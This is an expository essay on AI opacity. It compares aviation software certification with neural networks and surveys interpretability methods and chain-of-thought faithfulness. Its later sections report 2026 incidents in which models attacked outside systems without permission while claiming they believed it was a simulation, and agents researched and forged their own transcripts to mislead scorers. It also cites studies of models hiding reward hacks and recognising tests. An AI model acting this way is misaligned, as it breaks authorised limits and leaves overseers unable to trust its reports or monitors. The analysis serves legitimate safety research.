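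He makes a similar concession in his own post. When a language model contributes to a disaster, investigators may be able to show that its output was at fault, but they can't be confident about what inside the model produced that output. They therefore learn less from the disaster than they would from an air crash.

He also cites George Smith, a philosopher who worked as a specialist in turbine failures. Smith observed that in aviation, being unable to rule out a possible cause can be reason enough to protect against it. Airbus and EASA did something close to this when they grounded thousands of aircraft before investigators had reached firm conclusions. But they could do so only because they suspected a particular computer running a particular version of its software. The developer of a neural network may know that something inside it is wrong but have no specific causes to suspect.

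### Søgaard's test

Søgaard argues that size can make a clear model opaque. He also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't explain, in general, why it gives the outputs it does. It is *training-opaque* if they can't explain how its training data led to its weights.

To find the source of each kind, he adds one suspected feature at a time to two clear models. One is a small decision tree, such as a rule that accepts red cylinders and blue boxes and rejects blue cylinders and red boxes. The other is a Naive Bayes classifier, which sorts things by counting. To judge whether a film review is favourable, for example, it works out

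P(class | words) ∝ P(class) × P(word₁ | class) × P(word₂ | class) × …

If "dull" appears in 30 of 100 bad reviews and 5 of 100 good ones, the word counts six to one in favour of "bad".

Size makes both models inference-opaque but not training-opaque. Even if a Naive Bayes model contains a billion numbers, each is still a count that anyone can redo, and the order of counting makes no difference.

Incremental training is what makes a model training-opaque. A neural network learns from its examples a few at a time, and what it takes from each depends on what it has already learned. Suppose a tiny network has a single weight w, which is also its output, and each example moves w halfway towards the right answer. It starts at 0 and sees two examples, one with the answer 1 and one with the answer 0. If the 1 comes first, w moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If the 0 comes first, w stays at 0 and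 then moves to 0.5. The data are the same, but the result differs. A model that simply averaged the answers would give 0.5 either way. According to Søgaard, even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order of its examples. (He allows an exception for incremental methods that provably reach the same result in any order.)

He also rejects the common explanation that a neural network is opaque because its internal units have no defined meaning. Mass is the product of density and volume, and a decision tree that uses mass in place of those two measurements is no harder to read. A combination of inputs becomes obscure only when it involves too many inputs.

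Søgaard concludes that nothing about the opacity of neural networks is unique to them. This seems to support those who deny a sharp line between neural networks and aircraft, since size comes in degrees and airliners contain a lot of code. An engineer who had only an A320's code would find it inference-opaque too.

The people who build airliners rely on a written description of the code rather than on inspecting the code itself. The description divides the code into parts small enough to understand and gives the purpose of each. Neither a decision tree with a million questions nor a neural network comes with such a description. Without a division into parts that mean something to readers, both are too large to understand.

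Something similar is true of training. A developer can record the starting weights and the order of the examples, and Søgaard accepts that this would make the training accessible, but he compares explaining it to asking how someone came to be the person they are. The history of flight software is much easier to use because it consists of changes that people decided to make, along with their reasons. Airbus could treat the step from L103+ to L104 as a limited set of changes made for a purpose. Between two versions of a network, almost every weight may have changed, and the log records only the arithmetic that produced those changes.

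### What a network has learned

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, drew a related distinction in a 2022 paper that Søgaard discusses. *How-opacity* concerns how a network changes in response to data. Boge argues that *what-opacity*, which concerns what the network has learned, is a separate problem. For example, the developers of the network that relied on the word "portable" to read chest x-rays could have replayed every step of its training and still not known that it used the word.

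Boge believes that only deep neural networks have what-opacity. Søgaard doubts this, because other learning methods also produce large models whose parts have no defined meaning. He is probably right, but his objection extends what-opacity only to other learned systems, and an aircraft's conventional software is written by programmers rather than learned.

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, add that opacity depends on what people want a system for. Scientists who study human vision may find a neural network clearer than a rule-based program, because the network works more like a brain. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a simple decision tree as opaque as a network, since neither reveals the mechanism.

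They distinguish access opacity, link opacity and semantic opacity, and the first two are useful here. *Access opacity* means that people can't get at or can't take in the parts of a system that matter, such as its training data or the finished model. *Link opacity* means that people can't learn enough from a system about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the thing in the world it models.

Climate models and neural networks can both baffle their builders, but they differ in link opacity. A patched-together climate model has serious access opacity, since nobody can take in how its parts interact. But most of its equations still describe known physics, such as how warm air rises. A network trained on weather records might forecast just as well without any part of it corresponding to a law its developers could recognise, even if they could inspect every weight. Aircraft software is the least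 opaque of the three in both respects, because engineers can read it and know the aerodynamics behind its rules.

### Why learned components break the trail

EASA has to turn these distinctions into rules because companies want to put neural networks into aircraft. Developers of conventional systems specify behaviour by passing requirements down from one level to the next. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully in this way.

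For a network that finds the runway in camera images, a high-level requirement can state how often it must succeed and from what distance. The method fails at the next level down, because nobody can write a low-level requirement that specifies which patterns of pixels make a runway. If somebody could, the company could write ordinary code instead. The requirement therefore applies to the network as a whole, and no single weight has a reason that an engineer could look up.

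Statement coverage also stops being informative, because the program that runs a network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds, and processing a single picture may execute every line. Testers could report full coverage and know almost nothing about what the network had learned. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) traces the shortcomings of DO-178 to the change from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

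EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*. It covers the planned work that gives adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the network meets its requirements and copes with new data and disturbances. A company first defines the conditions in which the network will operate, which for the runway network might include ranges of distance, light and weather. It must then show that its data are correct and represent those conditions, check the training, and demonstrate good performance on data the network has not seen, if possible with a generalisation bound. The network must also stop learning before EASA approves it.

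This restores part of the trail. A reviewer can find out why a set of pictures is in the training data, for example because the network has to work in rain at night. But the trail doesn't cover the inside of the network. If the network missed a runway at dusk in snow, the records would show whether the data had included such scenes, and the company could add more. They wouldn't show which features of the images the network had relied on, or where else it might fail for the same reason. Airbus could answer that kind of question about the ELAC within a month.

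EASA allows for this gap in its 2024 guidance. It will at first accept no machine-learning component at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, because there is little operational experience and some of the necessary methods do not exist yet. For networks that learn from unlabelled data, it will at first accept only level D. Under these rules a network could not take over the job of the ELAC, since a fault there could break the aircraft. EASA also recognises that designers may not always be able to open the "black box" and may have to deal with the remaining risk in other ways.

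### Explanations for investigators and for pilots

The same guidance separates two kinds of explainability by who needs the explanation. *Development and post-operational explainability* is for the engineers who build or maintain a system, the officials who approve it and the people who investigate accidents. They need a very detailed view of how it works inside to connect inputs to outputs, find its limits and detect bias. *Operational explainability* is for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done. The detail and timing of their explanations must suit their work.

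A pilot close to the ground might need to know only that the neural network that locates the runway can no longer find it. An investigator a month later would want the pictures the network received and some account of why it failed on them. This difference closely matches the one between opacity to users and opacity to builders. A company could remove one kind of opacity and leave the other, since a well-designed warning light can tell the pilot enough even if nobody at the company knows why the network failed.

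EASA also wants these systems to record data for monitoring their safety in service and investigating accidents. Schliesser complained that language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, and this requirement would partly fill that gap in aviation. Investigators would still need tools for interpreting the network, since they can't tell from a log alone why an input led to an output.

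The rules are not yet final. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the proposal sets out a general framework, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to the regulations for each part of aviation.

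On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of its guidance. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to "advanced automation", in which the human may supervise from a distance or not be present at all. The agency took comments until 12 August, and in its September paper it still described the document as proposed. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have had a joint group since 2019 to write an industry standard called ED-324/ARP6983. The standard is meant to give the makers of learned components a process they can follow to win a regulator's approval, as DO-178C does for programmers.

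### A difference of kind or of degree

An airliner's code and a large neural network are both far too big for one person to understand by reading them unaided. The network is usually harder to understand, but the difference is one of degree.

At present, a neural network and an aircraft differ in kind in how opaque they are to the organisations that build them. Under DO-178C, low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them. An aircraft manufacturer therefore has a description, in human terms, of each part of its flight software, and someone else could rebuild the part from it. The developer of a neural network has the weights and the training procedure, but no such description. A kludged climate model falls in between, because programmers could rebuild many of its pieces but might not be able to predict how they would behave together.

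The arguments so far don't show that this difference is permanent. Interpretability researchers might be able to write the missing description after a network has been trained, and an experiment could show how close they are. One team would study a small network, such as the one that finds runways, and write down what each part does without listing any weights. A second team that had never seen the network would write a program from that description. The researchers would then compare the program with the network on new pictures, including ones that the network gets wrong.

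If one team describes how a runway-finding network works and a second team writes a program from that description, the important test is whether the program makes the network's mistakes. Any competent runway-finding program will match the network's output when the network is right. If the program also makes the same mistakes, the description has captured how this network works, and builders can make a network as readable as flight software with enough labour. If it matches only the correct outputs, the first team has described the task of finding runways but not how the network does it.

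One success would not settle the question for language models, which are vastly larger. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on increasingly large networks to see whether the work grew steadily or became impossible at some size. They should also try it on a tangled program that people wrote by hand. If the second team could not rebuild that either, the important distinction would be between orderly and disorderly systems, whether people wrote them or training produced them.

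## Whether explanations of neural networks report what caused the output

An explanation of a single output, like a description of a whole network, can fit the output without describing how the network reached it. A useful explanation must be *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the output, and understandable to the person who asked for it.

An explanation can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A printout of every multiplication behind a language model's answer would be completely faithful, but a reader would learn nothing from it. If the makers of the network that read chest x-rays partly by detecting the word "portable" added a program that gave the doctor a short reason, such as "shadow in the lower left lung", any doctor would understand it. But the explanation would be false if the network would have given the same answer without the shadow, even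 if the x-ray did show one.

Researchers can find out whether doctors understand an explanation by asking them. It is harder to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what caused the output, because there is usually no independent record of the true cause. Researchers therefore have to experiment. If they remove the cause an explanation names, the output should change. A counterfactual explanation, which tells an applicant what change would have led to a different decision, passes this test by definition. The explanation should also change if somebody alters the network, because an explanation that would be the same for any network can't be describing what happened inside this one.

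### Scoring the parts of an input

One of the oldest methods asks which parts of the input the output was most sensitive to. Let S be the score that a network gives to "pneumonia" and xᵢ the brightness of one pixel in the x-ray. The *saliency* of that pixel is

|∂S/∂xᵢ|,

which is how fast S would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The calculation is much like a step of training, except that the program holds the weights fixed and varies the input. It can do this for every pixel and draw the results as a heat map over the image.

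Saliency measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, which may not be what the doctor wants to know. Suppose a network computes S = min(1, a + b), where a and b are two signs of disease, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. When both signs are present, a slight change in one doesn't affect S, because the other is enough to keep S at 1. Both signs therefore get a saliency of zero, even though S would drop to 0 if both were absent.

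A later method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input, raises all the values together in small steps and adds up the effect of each. In the example, both signs contribute until they are halfway up, when S reaches 1, so each gets a credit of 0.5. This split is sensible, but it depends on what counts as blank. A black image and a grey one can produce different maps of the same x-ray, and nobody can tell from the network which to use.

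In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a faithful map should have changed a great deal. Maps made from plain gradients did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gave sharper pictures, hardly changed even when several layers were random. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and some methods produced much the same maps as they did for networks trained on the correct labels.

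"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that some saliency maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained network. This helps explain why people found the maps convincing. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird under the label "bird" naturally assumes that the network based the label on the bird.

Later researchers debated the checks, since the result can depend on the task and on how researchers measure the similarity of two maps. Passing them is also only a minimal requirement. In 2022 Adebayo and other colleagues trained networks on images with planted false cues, some of them hard to see, such as a blurred background. The explanations did little to help people discover a cue they did not already suspect. A heat map would not have helped Kroll's reviewer, who had no reason to show the credit model an applicant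 in different suits.

Newer methods have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance. Similarly, someone who tests 10,000 units of a neural network for a connection with lying, and accepts any result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time, should expect about 500 false discoveries.

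According to Méloux and colleagues, saliency scores and several ways of studying a network's internal activity can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing for an explanation to describe. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against other accounts of what the network might compute.

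### What a model writes about its own reasons

A language model can answer "why?" in ordinary sentences. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a *chain of thought*. Such text is easy to understand, so the only doubt is whether it is faithful to what caused the output.

In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. They used six kinds of hint. In one, the user mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In another, the prompt included the answer and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

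When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was almost certainly the reason, so a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it. Claude's mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%, with lower rates on the harder questions. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let the models score well without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

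The researchers knew the true cause because they had put it there, so the study can show that a long, sensible chain of thought can leave out the deciding factor. But a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. When it has to plan a long piece of work, it may need the written text to keep track, and the text is then more likely to contain what drove the result. So the 25% is not an estimate of how often chains of thought are faithful in general.

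Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI do more of their reasoning without writing it out, as Lindsey describes in a 2026 update. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

Models may also tamper with the record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses the report by METR, an outside evaluator, on the OpenAI agents that attacked unrelated computer systems in July. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. It also found small, successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

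There is some evidence that models can sometimes detect their own internal states. In an October 2025 paper listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers inserted activity associated with a concept into a model and asked whether it detected anything unusual. The best model named the concept about a fifth of the time, which is far more often than chance would allow but far too seldom to justify relying on a model's account of what it was doing.

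### Tracing the computation inside

The alternative is to look at the computation directly. Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common theory, called *superposition*, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers try to get around this by training a second network to imitate parts of the first, using units that are easier to interpret.

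Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The imitation has 30 million units, called *features*. Its training minimises, roughly,

(original activity − imitated activity)² + λ × (amount of feature activity),

where λ sets how strongly the training favours using only a few features at a time. Since each feature is active on relatively little text, a researcher can read the passages that activate it most and give it a label, such as "Texas".

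For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. They discard weak connections and group features with similar meanings to produce a diagram of the main steps, which they call an *attribution graph*. A set of connected features that does a particular job is a *circuit*.

In one of their examples, Haiku is prompted for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and correctly answers Austin. It might have worked out that the state was Texas or memorised a sentence containing both Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both a path through Texas and a more direct one.

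Such a graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by altering the activity of Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but those for naming a capital were largely unaffected. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that a representation of the state helped cause the answer.

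The same method also revealed planning that could not be seen in the output. When Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyming word were often active before the line began. Suppressing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found this planning in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Some of Haiku's activity has no counterpart in the imitation and appears in the graphs only as error. The graphs also do not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The experiments are not a fully independent test of the graphs, because the method of altering a feature guarantees some of the predicted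 effects on other features. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same paper gives an example of a model, Haiku, misdescribing its own arithmetic. Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, but when asked how it got there, it describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph shows two groups of features working in parallel, with no carrying. One group estimates the sum from rough sizes, getting about 92 from a number near 36 and another near 60. The other handles only last digits. One of its features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. The blogger ht0324, in a review also called *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, likens these features to multiplication tables that people learn by heart. Later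 features combine the two results. If the rough estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

Haiku's explanation is clear and would be correct in a classroom, but it is unfaithful because the model learned its explanation and its method separately. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments produced correct answers. Nothing in this training required the explanation to match the method. We have no evidence that the model could have given the true account, so we need not assume it was lying.

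Researchers can test the two accounts by suppressing features inside the model. If the graph is right, suppressing the rough-size features should make the tens digit wrong but not the last digit, and suppressing the last-digit features should do the opposite. If the model used the school method, an error in the units would often change the tens as well, because the carried 1 links the two columns.

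Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a coil that turns as the numbers increase. They propose that the models add by rotation. If one turn of the coil is a dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, the digit 6 sits at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

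A model could find the last digit of a sum by looking up the pair of digits in a table or by turning a dial. Both methods give the same answers, so the answers alone can't show which one the model uses. But moving the dial one extra position should shift every answer by one, while deleting a table entry should affect only the sums that use it. Méloux and colleagues regard this sort of ambiguity as a central weakness of the field. Even if an explanation fits all the evidence so far, a different one may fit it equally well.

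### The state of interpretability in December 2026

A team of specialists had to do a good deal of work to produce the graph of one sum, and a language model does a great many other things. Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to get a complete account of a model, but has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey reports that the company uses such translations as the basis for monitors on its deployed models.

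Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the main tool. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's activity, a long list of numbers h, into a paragraph of English. The second has to rebuild the numbers from the paragraph alone. The training adjusts both copies to minimise

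‖h − rebuilt h‖².

Anthropic says it uses this indirect procedure because nobody knows what thoughts the numbers encode, so nobody can grade the paragraph directly. If the second copy can rebuild the numbers, the paragraph must contain a good deal of information about them. But it can also contain wrong sentences that the second copy has learned to ignore. The training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, and the tool sometimes makes things up. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that a reader cannot trace a statement in the paragraph back to the activity that prompted it, which is possible, at least in principle, with an attribution graph.

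The tool does well in tests where researchers know the answer. In one benchmark, an AI investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model that was deliberately made to misbehave, and investigators did better with the translations than without them. This resembles the experiment with planted faults that would show what understanding adds to testing, and the result so far suggests that understanding helps. The tool also revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so, and other methods confirmed this.

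Other tools are cruder but improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report, as a preliminary result, a better version of a method for listing the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

At Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith and his colleagues judge their work by whether it helps with practical tasks that stand in for safety problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often detect when it was being tested, and wanted to see how it would behave if it couldn't. To suppress the relevant activity, researchers only had to compare the model's average activity on two sets of prompts and subtract the difference, without needing a map of the model. OpenAI researchers were more ambitious at that time and had trained small models with most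 weights fixed at zero, so that the remaining connections would be easier to follow.

Some researchers think the pessimism is premature. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He believes most neurons in far larger language models are easy to interpret too. If so, researchers could do without the imitation and its errors.

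He calls this a working hypothesis, and others doubt it. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Both sides could be right, because labelling every neuron would not show how billions of them combine to produce a decision.

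### What Anthropic could say about its own incidents

In the summer of 2026, companies had to explain real misconduct by their models. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found a fourth in August. In each case, a Claude model taking a security test entered outside organisations' systems without permission. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

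Anthropic said in July that its Claude models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly written that they believed this. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

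For the September assessment, investigators read the chains of thought, stopped the recorded runs at various points to ask the model questions, reran the model from those points with parts of the record changed, and examined its internal activity. They were most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

Researchers first checked whether the model could recognise the real internet. They showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way.

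The reruns tested whether the model's stated belief had caused its actions. At one decisive point, the investigators added signs that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. The belief can't have had much influence if the model acted the same way once it doubted it. However, a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. So the belief had some influence, and the investigators describe the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it carry on.

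The tests gave more support to the reason stated by another of the models, Claude Opus 4.7. It had written that its target was a real company but that the attack was part of the exercise. It engaged with the target in about 69% of the unaltered reruns and 67% of those with further proof that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model's belief that it had permission therefore seems to have been a cause of what it did. That doesn't justify the attack. When the investigators asked who had given permission, the model always conceded that it had none.

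A third model, an internal research system, stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When investigators reran the model from that moment, it backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. The transcript included the correct reason for stopping but not how unlikely that reason was to make the model stop, so a reader would take the decision as a sign of good character.

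The evidence from inside the models was the weakest. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, a translation of its activity indicated the opposite. Internal signs of doubt were slightly more common in sentences containing these descriptions than in comparable ones (11.6% of positions against 8.2%). Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive. Some translations described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the phrase may have just summarised the text. The investigators said they still trusted the chains of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more practice in reading them, which is an odd position after July but probably reflects the limits of the alternatives.

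They could not say whether Mythos 5 had in some sense known better, and they disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They did not find a single root cause in its training, but they did find one decision that probably made things worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. The company released the other, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now calls removing those exercises a mistake. Anthropic could explain its own decision far more confidently than it could explain the model's behaviour.

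Unfaithful reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When investigators ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's chain of thought repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. When they removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Anthropic was investigating itself, and it relied on its own models to classify much of the evidence. It has since given METR access for an independent investigation. METR had less to work with at OpenAI. Henry notes that it spent six days on site with colleagues from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and studied some 1,300 transcripts. It could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of the model's internal activity in either organisation's report. Without the model, nobody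 could do the kind of reruns that overturned Anthropic's first explanation.

### What would make these explanations reliable

Anthropic's reruns worked because someone checked the predictions that followed from an explanation. A proper trial would do the same with several hundred models. Most would have a planted fault, such as a cue that makes them favour certain loan applicants, and the rest would be untouched. Investigators who don't know which models have a fault would explain each model's behaviour and write down in advance what removing the supposed cause should do.

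The untouched models matter as much as the others, because a method that finds a hidden motive in every model is as useless as the scan that appeared to find emotions in the salmon. A control group without the tools would show whether the tools improve on a good guess.

Faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the investigators should also examine older models whose real faults were discovered only later. The hardest test would include models trained to give misleading accounts of themselves. If the explanations remained accurate for those models, an investigator could rely on them even when they contradicted what the model said about itself. If they were accurate only for the planted faults, investigators could use them to decide what to test next, but would still have to confirm each explanation by experiment.

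## What disclosure achieves for people who use recommender systems

People who use a feed can't confirm an explanation by experiment because they don't have access to the system. But a neural network is only one part of a recommender system. People at the company wrote much of the rest, and the company can choose to publish it. The social network X, formerly Twitter, published a large part of its system in 2023 and more in 2026, so its feed is a good test of what disclosure can do.

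### How a feed is ranked

When someone opened Twitter's main feed in 2023, the system began by gathering about 1,500 candidate posts. As Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe it, about half came from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere. A simple model narrowed the pool. Then a neural network predicted how likely this particular user was to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. Next, a formula combined the predictions into a score,

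S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight that Twitter gave to that reaction. The system sorted the posts by score. Finally, according to *Context-Based Tweet Engagement Prediction* (2023), it removed posts from accounts the user had blocked, broke up runs of posts by the same author and mixed in advertisements.

Twitter published the weights. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply counted for 27 times as much as a retweet in the first version of the file. The company soon replaced the file, and *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, gives the new weight for a reply as 13.5. The table uses the second set of weights, including the one for negative feedback listed by PostEverywhere,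 a company that sells social media tools. It compares a friend's holiday photo with a stranger's political post that would infuriate the user. The probabilities are invented, and the example ignores all other reactions.

| Reaction | Weight (2023) | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Political post: probability | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
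| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| **Score** | | | **0.218** | | **0.363** |

The political post ranks higher, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo and six times as likely to ask to see less of the political post. Its lead comes from the predicted reply, and the formula weights angry and friendly replies equally.

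In August 2026 X published a new set of weights. A reply now counts for 5, and a click on "not interested" for −43.2. If the predictions stay the same and all the negative feedback consists of those clicks, the photo scores 0.148 and the political post 0.115, which reverses their order. An employee can make this change by editing two numbers, without retraining anything.

The change probably had less effect than the example suggests, because the two scores were fairly close. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking system as a simulation and put in the new weights. The new order of posts was almost identical to the old one, with a correlation of 0.995.

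### What X published in 2026

X released the code of a redesigned system in January 2026. In the documentation, which HackerNoon reproduces, X says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each user's reactions from their past behaviour. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised a new release every four weeks with notes on the changes, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. But X left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*.

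In July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase. Hutchinson pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short (*Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026). This time Musk also said that X would invite outsiders to check that the running system matched the published code (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026).

The release of 13 August was much fuller and included the weights, many of the filters and the code that trains the ranking model. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main weights. Copying a post's link counts for 20, following its author for 4 and liking it for 0.5, while muting the author counts for −58.8 and reporting the post for −234.

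JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the code, describes how X then scores and selects posts. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and X adjusts their weighted sum. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, so that no author fills the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. X can move one post by a little-known author up to around fifteenth place to give it a chance of being seen. The system then picks 50 posts to show 35, which leaves spares to replace any that the final safety filters remove. Those filters are stricter for strangers' posts, so a post can vanish from recommendations while the author's followers still see it.

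X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where people who post regularly can download a list of the labels X has applied to their accounts and posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's report on the page. Someone whose audience suddenly shrinks could use the list to check whether a spam label was responsible.

*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists what X held back, including the numbers the ranking model learned in training, the system that selects advertisements, and several of the cutoffs at which a filter acts. Readers on Slashdot raised the more basic objection that nobody outside X can tell whether the published code is the code X runs. The outside check Musk promised in July would settle this.

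Published weights also go out of date. On 20 October Musk announced two more changes to X's ranking. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

### Choices, predictions and effects

Code reveals some things about a feed much better than others. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point about Twitter's 2023 code release in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argued that three things matter for understanding how a feed affects people: how the company configured the system, what the models learned, and how users and the system influence each other over time.

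The configuration includes the company's objective and the weights. Li and Gao call the predictions a forecasting task and the weights a judgement by the platform. X decided that a reply should count for ten times as much as a like, and it can choose whether to tell users. If it doesn't, the result is opacity to users, which disclosure can quickly end. X chose to withhold its weights in January and to publish them in August. Narayanan noted that the 2023 weights were not in the code, because Twitter adjusted them so often that it stored them separately. A platform could therefore publish its weights without publishing any code.

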